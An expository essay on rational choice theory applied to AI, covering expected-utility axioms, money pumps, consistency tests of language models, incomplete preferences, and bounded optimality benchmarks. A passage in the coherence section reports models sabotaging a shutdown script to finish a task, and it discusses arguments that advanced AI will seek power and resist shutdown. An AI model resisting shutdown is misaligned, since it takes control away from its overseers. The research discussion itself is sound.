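| Continuity | Some mix of the best and the worst beats the middle option, and some other mix is worse than it | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 with pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z |

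According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which

X ≿ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y.

We can find Maya's utility function from her preferences. We assign a utility of 1 to her best outcome, staying dry with her hands free, and 0 to getting soaked. We then find the lottery between these two outcomes that she likes exactly as much as carrying an umbrella. If that lottery has a 0.7 chance of the best outcome, carrying an umbrella has a utility of 0.7. When the probability of rain is r, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 1 − r, so she should take the umbrella whenever r is above 0.3.

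The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Replacing u with au + b, for any positive a and any b, describes the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. It is therefore meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another. The theorem applies even if Maya calculates nothing, as long as she chooses as if she did. It takes the probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a related theorem that derives both the probabilities and the utilities from an agent's preferences.

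### Money pumps and sure losses

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that violates them can end up paying for nothing. For example, an AI agent rents computing power for a company from one of three providers, A, B and C. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay €1 to switch. It starts with A. A broker offers C in exchange for A and €1, then B for C and €1, and finally A for B and €1. The agent accepts each offer. It now has A again but is €3 poorer, and the broker can repeat the cycle. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

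Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson requires that the agent know in advance what choices it will face. This requirement is right, since anyone can lose money through ignorance. Few brokers look for such agents, and the company could forbid repeated switching. But the agent would still have a problem, because it is willing to pay to leave A and then pay to come back, although nothing about A has changed.

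Inconsistent beliefs can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose a forecasting model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. By its own probabilities, €0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and for one that pays €1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells it both for €1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the model gets €1 back and loses €0.20 whatever the weather. Counting each ticket's €1 payout as its stake, the total stake is €2 and the guaranteed loss is 0.1 per unit staked. If the model had assigned each outcome a probability of 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from it for €0.80 and collected €1.

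The bookmaker needs to know only that it will either rain or not. Logical induction applies a similar idea to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or disproved. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) summarises the method.

### Tests without an answer key

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) proposes using this kind of reasoning to test AI systems. A representation theorem, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, states that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective explains it. An evaluator can therefore ask a language model invented questions and check its answers against one another to see whether they satisfy the axioms, without knowing the right answers. If they do, some belief or utility function fits them all, and no further test of the same answers could show the model to be irrational by that standard. Since an evaluator can ask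 only finitely many questions, Andrews uses theorems designed for finite sets of answers.

For beliefs, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that no combination of bets can guarantee a loss to someone betting at a given set of probabilities if and only if the set is consistent with a probability distribution. To apply this test, the evaluator asks for the probabilities of several logically related events, such as rain in Boston, rain in New York, and rain in both, then uses a standard optimisation method to find the combination of bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. This profit is 0.1 for the forecasting model above and zero for coherent probabilities.

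For choices, Andrews uses a theorem by Sydney Afriat about shopping. For example, an agent might spend €10 on coffee and tea on each of two days.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What it buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | €1 | €2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | €8 |
| Day 2 | €2 | €1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | €8 |

On each day the agent could have bought the other day's basket and had €2 left. Its day 1 choice therefore reveals that it prefers 2 coffees and 4 teas, and its day 2 choice reveals the opposite preference. Together these choices violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if a chain of choices reveals one basket to be at least as good as another, the agent must not choose the second when the first is cheaper. Afriat proved that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if they maximise some utility function that rises with the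 amount of each good. Without the requirement that utility rises, any choices would qualify, because they would all maximise a function that gives every basket zero.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how badly choices break the axiom. We count a choice as revealing a preference over another basket only if that basket would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here each alternative cost 8/10 of the budget, so the contradiction persists for any e above 0.8, and the index is 0.8. Perfectly consistent choices score 1. Andrews warns that interpretations such as reading 0.8 as a fifth of the budget wasted are contested.

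An agent could pass both tests and still fail to connect its beliefs to its choices. Suppose it can buy rain claims and dry claims, which pay €3 if it rains or stays dry, respectively. At first, a rain claim costs €2 and a dry claim €1, and the agent spends €5 on two rain claims and one dry one. Later both cost €1.50, and it spends €45 on 10 rain claims and 20 dry ones. These choices satisfy Afriat's axiom, because the agent could not have afforded the second purchase the first time. But a cautious investor, for whom each extra euro is worth no more than the last, will buy more rain claims than dry ones at twice the price only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. The first purchase therefore implies a probability of rain of at least 2/3, while the second, by the same reasoning, implies one of at most 1/2.

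Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the condition that rules out every contradiction of this sort. Choices meet it if and only if a single belief and a single risk-averse utility function for money explain them all. The condition may be too strict, since an agent that needs more money on wet days than on dry ones could reasonably make both purchases. Looser versions exist for such cases. Andrews found no one who had tested a language model against the condition.

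### How consistent are language models?

Researchers have used Afriat's test on language models since 2023. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to divide budgets in four areas: risky investments, payments now or later, sharing with another person, and food. Andrews reports that the model's average index was above 0.997 in all four. It was more consistent than people who made the same kinds of choices. Its consistency changed little when the researchers varied the randomness of its answers or told it to answer as someone of a particular age or gender, but it was affected by how the questions described the choices.

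A score of 0.997 is less impressive if the test is easy. Each question offered only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets, so the model had few chances to make inconsistent choices. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models with simulated random choices on similar tests, and all four scored significantly higher. Their scores therefore reflect more than luck, though questions with more goods would be a harder test.

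Giving a model a role can reduce this consistency. Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that models satisfied Afriat's axiom substantially less often when told to answer as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert. An economist and a biologist may reasonably want different things, so a model that plays both need not answer consistently across the two roles. Andrews therefore recommends keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions. A company that deploys a model in a specialist role should test it in that role, since a good score without the role may not carry over.

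Models also do better when they reason before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored each by the share of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Across several families and sizes, models that wrote out their thinking first scored consistently higher than models that answered at once. When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reasoned before choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum.

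The same model was much less steady in other respects. With fear-inducing prompts, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was much better on average. It also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance, an attitude that conflicts with expected utility theory when an agent has to supply its own probabilities. Emotional prompts lowered its axiom scores only modestly, so a model can be fairly consistent under each prompt but choose quite differently from one prompt to the next.

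Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, showed twelve models menus of investments, each with an expected return and a level of risk, and required a single-token answer, which left the models no time to think. The models ranked investments consistently and almost never picked one that was worse than another in every respect. But moving an investment to another place on the menu could change how much a model favoured it. So could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one already there, which should not affect a choice between the original two. These changes mostly affected how strongly a model preferred one option, so they altered its choice only when it preferred two options almost equally.

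The two results are reasonably consistent. Quick answers keep the broad order of preference, but the presentation adds noise, and reasoning seems to remove some of it. Neither experiment shows whether a model's choices follow from its stated beliefs. The nearest evidence comes from Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for both probabilities and decisions. According to Andrews, the probabilities did not fully explain the decisions.

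### Consistent and wrong

A coherent agent can be badly mistaken. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0 and no rain a probability of 1 during the monsoon has consistent beliefs, so a bookmaker cannot sell them two bets that together lose money whether or not it rains. *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires a rational agent's decisions to be grounded in facts about the world, in addition to requiring logical consistency, indifference to irrelevant context, and the ability to rank options.

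In practice, consistency and accuracy tend to go together. Paleka and colleagues (2025), whose results Andrews summarises, asked models to forecast logically related events and measured how much a trader could gain from the contradictions. They found substantial contradictions even in models that reasoned at length, but the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. In another study that Andrews cites, training a model on how events turned out reduced its contradictions on the same tests, although the training did not reward consistency. An inconsistent set of forecasts must contain at least one error, so a consistency test is an easy way to find some of a model's mistakes before the events occur, though it will miss errors that are consistent with one another.

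Coherent goals can also be terrible. An agent that wants to cause as much suffering as possible, and ranks every lottery accordingly, satisfies all four axioms. Andrews accepts this and presents the tests as a supplement to other ways of evaluating and training models. One of the studies in that paper, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), found that larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had objectionable goals. Making a harmful agent more consistent may lead it to do more harm, because it will waste less effort working against itself.

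The objection refutes the view that coherence measures good behaviour. But coherence is still useful for diagnosis because it does not depend on what the model's goal is. If a model's choices are consistent, an evaluator can reasonably ask what utility function they maximise and whether anyone should want it maximised, but these questions do not apply to inconsistent choices because they maximise no utility function.

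### When the same question gets different answers

Language models' output is usually partly random, so evaluators can ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the variation. Hägele and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a systematic part and a random part, and found that the random share grew as models became larger and reasoned for longer. They concluded that coherence declines with scale.

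Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reporting that most of the usual measures of consistency show the opposite trend in Hägele and colleagues' own data. The share of errors that are random can also mislead. If a small model makes 30 systematic errors and 10 random ones, and a larger model makes 5 of each, the random share rises from a quarter to a half even though the number of random errors falls.

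Graham and colleagues also argue that a coherent model can give different answers to the same question. The question may be ambiguous, and the model may interpret it differently each time. For example, some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their task, which looked like self-preservation. The resistance mostly disappeared when other researchers made clear in the instructions that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task. The model may also be indifferent between the options. Mazeika and colleagues had made models choose which country's citizens to save. When Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose it every time.

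To exclude both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either involved high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another language model then sorted the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the measure of incoherence is

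H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

H is 0 when all twenty answers are compatible, about 0.20 when one is incompatible with the other nineteen, and about 0.69 when the answers split evenly between two positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, which is the average that would result if about three in ten questions had one incompatible answer and the rest had none.

Models that researchers had deliberately trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour did much worse, with averages 0.10 to 0.85 higher. When Graham and colleagues asked one of them, trained to write insecure code, who it was 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities. GPT-4.1, the model it came from, gave the same identity every time. Safety researchers study such models as examples of what a misaligned AI might be like, but if a model's account of itself changes from one answer to the next, it is hard to say that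 it has a misaligned goal. However, the two least coherent of these models had also become worse at school mathematics, by 16 and 20 points, so part of their incoherence may be general damage from the training.

Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary models' low scores don't prove that they are coherent, because the questions were designed to catch only glaring contradictions. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test, based on the principle that if a model chooses A when B is also on offer, making A better shouldn't cause it to switch to B. Models at every level of ability often failed it. These failures are harder to explain by ambiguity. Indifference could explain some of them if the model made its first choice at random, but a model that is indifferent between A and B should prefer the improved A to B.

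### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

An improved option might fail to win for another reason. Thornley asks us to imagine choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You might prefer neither, even with a dollar added to the egg. If you were indifferent, as most people are between two pots of ten dollars, the extra dollar would decide your choice. Thornley calls your attitude to the egg and the album a preferential gap. It violates completeness, and no utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar, which you prefer to the egg alone.

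Ordinary tests can't detect incomplete preferences, because they force a choice. Buchanan and Foster's test of completeness, for example, checks only whether the model names one of the options offered. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can make a fully rational person look irrational. Developers often collect the human feedback used to train AI systems this way.

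Gaps in an agent's preferences matter for the coherence argument, a well-known argument about advanced AI. Its first premise is that certain theorems show that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, which is worse than some alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Its second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue dominated strategies. The argument concludes that these systems will act as if they maximise expected utility. Many people who make the argument go on to predict that such systems will seek power and resist shutdown.

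Thornley objects that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's both link the axioms to a utility function without mentioning dominated strategies. The sure-loss theorems involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining arguments are money pumps. Gustafsson has offered one for each axiom, but the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. The case for continuity is also weaker, because an agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk of some disaster, which is strange but not a sure loss.

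So the argument needs a money pump against incomplete preferences. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. A trader offers you the album for both, and since you don't prefer either side of the trade, you might accept. The trader then offers you the egg alone for the album, and you might accept again. You now have the egg but not the dollar, which is worse than what you started with. But nothing in your preferences forced you to make either trade. You can avoid the loss by never choosing anything you like less than something you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

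Thornley shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could require it to act against its preferences only if it ruled out B, because B is worse than A, and left C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would not have turned down A.

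A critic replied under Thornley's post with a small theorem. Suppose an agent would pay to move from situation A to B, and from B to C. If no one can pump money from it, it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Otherwise it would lose money by going round the cycle and end up where it started. The critic argued that this deserves to be called a coherence theorem, and that others had already questioned completeness. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it rules out only cycles, which falls far short of showing that an agent must maximize expected utility. By the end they largely agreed about the mathematics, and also that no coherence theorem can show by itself that an AI will have goals.

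John Wentworth and David Lorell made a more substantial reply, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by its own standards if it fills them in advance. For example, two flatmates share a mushroom pizza and swap it only if both approve. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Someone offers them anchovy for the mushroom, and then pepperoni for the anchovy. One flatmate vetoes the first swap because he hates anchovy, and the other would veto the second because she loves it. As a pair, they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings, so they miss out on the pepperoni. If each had promised to waive one veto, both would have been better off.

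Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that foresight is enough to solve this problem. Flatmates who foresee both offers will compare whole plans. Since accepting both swaps ends with pepperoni and accepting neither ends with mushroom, they will reject the plan of accepting neither without having to agree about anchovy. Petersen proposes a rule under which the agent picks any acceptable plan that no other available plan beat at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty, provided its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. The problem remains if the flatmates can't foresee the second offer. A designer who expected an agent to face unforeseen offers might do well to build it without gaps in its preferences, and training might remove those gaps without anyone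 intending it.

A reader of Petersen's article objected that the rule merely moves the filling of gaps to the first step, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen's example of a hungry and thirsty mule partly answers this. The mule can't compare hay with water, so it sets off towards one of them arbitrarily. From then on we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the other. A utility function may therefore be good enough for predicting an agent halfway through a plan, but the gap still matters when designing an agent. Thornley hopes to use gaps to build an AI that lets people shut it down, which would fail if the AI came to prefer staying on.

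Incomplete preferences create a difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone tapes a dollar to the first box. Each box is equally likely to hold either item, so the first seems better by a dollar, and one principle requires you to prefer it. Another principle permits you not to, because however the coin landed, you are comparing the egg with the album, and adding a dollar to one of them doesn't give you a preference. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the first principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. If they are right, an agent with incomplete preferences must take the box with the dollar, even though it knows that it would have no preference between the boxes if it could see inside them.

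## What limits an agent, and how to judge it within those limits

Someone who has to choose between two closed boxes has limited information, which is one kind of bound. A bound is a fact about a system's situation, whereas bounded rationality is a family of standards for judging choices made under such limits. If a chess program has three minutes left on its clock, that is a bound, and we should be able to use a theory of bounded rationality to judge whether spending two of them on the next move would be wise. The distinction matters because a limit doesn't excuse every choice made under it, and the program can still use its three minutes badly.

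### Information, time, memory and computation

A bound on information limits what a system can observe. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, could learn the heights of its blocks only through a noisy tool. A bound on computation limits the number of steps a system can carry out. Chess players can see the whole board, but perfect play is still out of reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon pointed out that an exhaustive search would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. A bound on time limits how long a system has to answer. A faster processor can do more computation before a deadline, but the deadline stays the same. A bound on memory limits what a system can store, or how much text a language model can take into account at once.

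A tighter bound can even leave agents better off. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting always gives a player a higher score in that round. If both can reason without limit and know which round is the last, they will defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. Unless the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the players have an equilibrium in which they essentially cooperate. Part of the reason is that a machine with very few states can't count the rounds, so it can't wait until the last one to defect.

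### Satisficing

Simon's best-known alternative to maximising is satisficing, which means looking through the options until one reaches a preset aspiration level, then taking it. Suppose an AI agent is booking a hotel room. Room ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the agent loses the equivalent of 2 points for each room it looks at.

| Aspiration level | Average number of looks | Average rating of the room | Rating minus cost of looking |
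|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The best level here is 80. With an 80-point room in hand, another look has a one in five chance of finding a better room, which would be 10 points better on average. The expected gain is therefore 2 points, equal to the 2 points deducted for looking.

This calculation requires knowing how the ratings are distributed. Satisficing doesn't, which is much of its appeal, but an agent that sets its level badly can search far too long or stop far too soon. Simon at first regarded satisficing as second best, a strategy for people who "have not the wits to maximize". Engineers now use it deliberately, for instance when they train a classifier to be as accurate as possible while requiring only that its running time and false-alarm rate stay below set limits.

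Russell and Subramanian object that satisficing fixes the agent's design and leaves only the aspiration level to adjust. A program that sorted the rooms by price and district before looking at any of them might do better than the one-by-one search at every aspiration level.

### Ecological rationality

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues judge a rule of thumb by how well it suits the environment in which someone uses it, a standard they call ecological rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the way birds feed. Where most insects are on plants, a bird that picks them off leaves does better than one that catches them in the air, but neither method is better everywhere.

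Simple rules can be more accurate than complicated ones, as well as easier to compute. Linear regression predicts an outcome by giving each clue the weight that best fits past data. Tallying counts the clues for and against. On small sets of data, tallying often predicts new cases better, because regression fits its weights partly to accidents of the sample. The psychologist Robyn Dawes used an equally crude rule to predict whether couples would call themselves happy. He subtracted how often they fought from how often they made love. All twelve unhappy couples fought more often than they made love, but only two of the thirty happy couples did.

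The advantage of a simple rule comes from limited information, so it shrinks as the data grow. It also depends on choosing the right rule. In one comparison across many data sets, nearly every set had some simple rule that predicted it well, but no simple rule did well on all of them. An evaluator who calls a shortcut rational therefore has to specify the 	settings in which it is rational.

### From perfect rationality to bounded optimality

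Russell and Subramanian compared four standards, looking for one that a designer could aim for and a real machine could meet. Suppose a program assigns vans to urgent deliveries and loses 1 point for each second of delay. A quick program takes 1 second and its assignments score 6 points on average, which leaves 5. A thorough program takes 7 seconds and its assignments score 10, which leaves 3. The quick program is better overall because the thorough program's better assignments don't make up for the extra delay.

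A perfectly rational agent would take the best action immediately and net 10. Since no real program can do this, perfect rationality is useful as an upper limit but not as a target for design.

Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return the answer that was right when it started computing. The thorough program meets this standard but is still the worse choice. In chess, Russell and Subramanian write, a calculatively rational program finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It also ignores what happens while it is computing, including running out of time and losing the game.

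Metalevel rationality takes the cost of thinking into account. For each decision, the agent carries out whichever computation leads to the best result after that cost. The British statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. Suppose half the deliveries are easy, and the quick program earns 10 on those but only 2 on the hard ones. The ideal is to use the quick program for easy deliveries and the thorough one for hard ones, which would net 6 on average. But the agent has to find out which kind it is facing. If that takes 2 seconds, the results are:

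| Program | Easy delivery | Hard delivery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 − 1 = 9 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 5 |
| Thorough | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 3 |
| Check, then use the better program | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 4 |

The effort of deciding how to decide outweighs the benefit here. Russell and Subramanian argue that this is common, because choosing the best computation is often harder than solving the original problem.

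They therefore propose bounded optimality, which applies to whole programs instead of single actions or computations. For a machine M and a set of environments **E** with known probabilities, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M,

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l. If the three programs in the table are the only ones available, the quick one is bounded-optimal. If checking took half a second, the third program would average 5.5 and replace it. If more than three-quarters of deliveries were hard, the thorough program would be best.

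Some program always meets this standard, because the maximum covers only programs that the machine can run, but that program is hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they are "not yet ready to announce" which is best at chess. The designer, rather than the agent, has to do the optimising. Because of this difficulty, they also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program can meet even if it needs a machine faster by some constant factor to match the best program on large problems.

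A bounded-optimal program can also get particular cases badly wrong. The quick program mishandles every hard delivery, and an evaluator who saw only those would call it irrational. To judge whether it is, the evaluator would also need to know how often hard deliveries occur and what other programs the machine could have run.

### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian apply the idea to a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sorts them into bins. It can run any of several recognition programs, each with a quality q and a running time t. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by the same amount c, they prove that the best plan is to run the single program with the highest q − ct. If there is a fixed deadline, the best plan is to run the most accurate program that finishes in time.

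Real letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine has to deal with each one before the next arrives. It may do better by running a fast program first and slower ones afterward, so that it has a rough answer if the next letter comes early and a better one if the letter comes late.

They simulated this with 40 networks that took between 1 and 40 seconds. They assumed that accuracy after t seconds was 1 − e^(−0.9t), or about 59% after one second and 99% after five. The best sequence performed best when letters arrived every ten seconds on average, where it outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. A different accuracy curve would change the size of these gains, but not the reason for keeping a rough answer ready.

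### The value of a further computation

An agent that can stop thinking at any point needs some way to decide when. The value of computation compares what it expects to achieve after another step with what it could achieve by acting now:

VOC(c) = E[max over a of EU(a | b′)] − max over a of EU(a | b) − cost(c).

Here c is the computation, a is an action, EU is expected utility, b is what the agent believes now, and b′ is what it will believe after the computation. The agent doesn't yet know b′, so the formula averages over its possible values.

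Suppose route A is certain to earn 6 points, while route B is equally likely to earn 10 or 0. Without further thought, the agent should take A. If a computation would reveal which value B has, the agent would take B half the time and A the other half, averaging 8 points. The computation is therefore worth 2 points, not counting the resources it uses. If B could earn only 5 or 1, the computation would be worth nothing, because the agent would take A whatever it learned.

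Looking only one step ahead can undervalue a computation that is useful only because it makes later ones possible. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes models of human planning that address this by evaluating whole sequences of computations.

These models belong to resource-rational analysis, an approach to psychology that Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set out in 2020. It assumes that people tend to use the mental strategy with the greatest expected utility after a deduction for the time and effort the thinking takes. The researcher specifies the task, the strategies a mind could use and how much time and effort each takes, then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do. One such model explains the feeling that a forgotten name is on the tip of your tongue as a signal that it is worth searching a little longer.

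The same idea can train a language model. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), whose method Oh and Gobet summarise, rewarded a chain of reasoning by

ln(probability of the right answer with the reasoning) − ln(probability without it) − γ × number of tokens,

where γ is the price of a token. If γ is 0.001, reasoning that raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.5 is worth up to 693 tokens, while reasoning that raises it from 0.90 to 0.99 is worth only 95. Models trained in this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

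### Paying for information

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) offer a model that doesn't need a list of programs or running times. The agent starts with a default policy p₀, such as a habit or a random guess, and pays for moving away from it. It chooses the policy p that maximises

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/p₀(a)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the policy has moved from the default, in units of information, and 1/β is the price of each unit. The solution is a softmax, a rule that favours better actions without always choosing the best:

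p(a) = p₀(a)e^(βU(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is zero, the agent keeps to its default. As β grows, it approaches perfect rationality.

Suppose the mouse gets 1 point for finding the cheese, which is on one of two sides, and loses half a point for each bit of information it uses. If its default is a coin toss, the formula gives a probability of 0.8 for the cheese side. That policy uses 0.28 bits and scores 0.8 − 0.14 = 0.66 on average. Always going to the cheese uses a full bit and scores 0.5, no better than guessing. So a mouse that errs 20% of the time may be doing as well as it can. With a random default, this is the same formula that MacDermott and colleagues use to measure goal-directedness, so we can't tell from their score whether the mouse is limited or only half interested in the cheese.

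The model's weakness is that the information a decision requires doesn't indicate how much computation it takes. Choosing between two chess moves requires at most one bit, whether the better move is obvious or would take a computer a week to find.

### Do language models ration their reasoning?

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave language models six problems at a time and one budget to divide among them. It included 50 of these contests in each of three subjects: olympiad-style mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. Every contest had three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order. The budget was a number of tokens or, when models had tools, a number of commands. Commands that did some computing, such as running a test, counted towards the limit, but saving a file did not. Because some models write much more than others, each model's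 budget was either 20% or 80% of what it had used without a limit.

Wang and colleagues also gave each model every problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels, to see what it could have achieved. They used the success rates to find the division of the contest budget that would have produced the most correct answers. Each of the six problems could receive one of six levels, including zero, so there were 46,656 divisions to compare. The table gives the average number of programming problems solved out of six, followed by the number for the best division.

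| Model | No tools, 20% | No tools, 80% | Tools, 20% | Tools, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.38 / 3.12 | 3.06 / 4.62 | 2.60 / 4.90 | 4.10 / 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.42 / 2.94 | 3.44 / 5.24 | 2.78 / 2.96 | 4.72 / 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.68 / 1.88 | 1.72 / 2.08 | 2.02 / 3.90 | 4.06 / 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.20 / 2.28 | 2.96 / 3.88 | 1.00 / 3.00 | 1.38 / 3.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.68 / 1.28 | 2.60 / 3.12 | 1.92 / 2.00 | 4.80 / 5.53 |
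| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 / 1.88 | 2.68 / 3.48 | 2.24 / 3.56 | 4.52 / 5.08 |

Across all three subjects, the best division beat the model in 71 of 72 such comparisons and tied in the other, where Claude Opus 4.8 was doing mathematics with tools on the smaller budget. Without tools, the models fell short of the best score by an average of 1.16 problems out of six. Tools reduced the shortfall, as a share of the best score, in 27 of 36 comparisons, and the larger budget reduced it in 23 of 36.

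This benchmark is strict because it uses success rates that the models didn't know when the contest began, so part of the shortfall reflects missing information rather than bad choices. The rates also come from only five runs at each level, so picking the highest ones selects some that were high by luck. Splitting the budget equally is a fairer comparison because it requires no knowledge of the problems. On the larger budget without tools, an equal split beat the models' own choices for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, and for four according to its results section. That calculation also favors the equal split, since it counts a problem as solved if any of the model's 25 solo runs solved it within its share of the budget.

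The effect of order is better evidence that the models ration their output poorly, because a problem's place in the list was unrelated to its difficulty. Without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, on both budgets. On the smaller budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of a model's output, when an equal share would have been 16.7%. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average when Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked for only one.

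When models had tools, their reasons for failure depended on the budget. With the smaller budget, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had used it up on other problems, which explained 95% of such misses for Hy-3 and 66% for GPT-5.5. With the larger budget, they more often stopped partway through a problem they had solved when given it alone, which accounted for 67% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses and 55% of GPT-5.5's. Four of the models changed strategy in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs in response to what they observed, while Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never did.

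Wang and colleagues then tried controlling how three models spent their budget, by making them take one step on every problem before taking a second step on any. In programming, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.60 to 4.10 and improved the other two models' scores as well. Results in the other subjects were mixed, and Hy-3's score on abstract puzzles fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that a first attempt at a program is informative because the model can compile and test it, whereas a brief look at an abstract puzzle uses up budget without showing whether more work would help.

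The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 need particular care, because Wang and colleagues ran both with thinking mode switched off. Without tools, GPT-5.5's smaller budget for six abstract puzzles was only 36 tokens, so we can learn little from it about how the model would ration long reasoning.

### Where the other studies agree and disagree

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, found the same dependence on order in seven models that reason at length. They set exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, told the models how many points each question was worth, and gave them one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. In the 20-question exams, the effort spent on a question had a correlation of −0.48 with its position but only 0.11 with its points. In one set of 10-question exams, an average of 32%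 of the reasoning went to questions that the same model had failed even with up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone.

When told to plan, the models spread their effort over more questions but did not direct it better. Among the five smaller models, the share of questions that received serious work in the longest exams rose from 40% to 54%, but effort matched the questions' point values even less closely than before. Whether the models' own division of effort beat an equal split depended on the length of the exam. Their division scored 2.6 points higher on average with 5 questions, about the same with 10, and lower for all seven models with 20, by an average of 5 points. So working in order isn't always a mistake, because with few questions, concentrating on the early ones can at least finish them.

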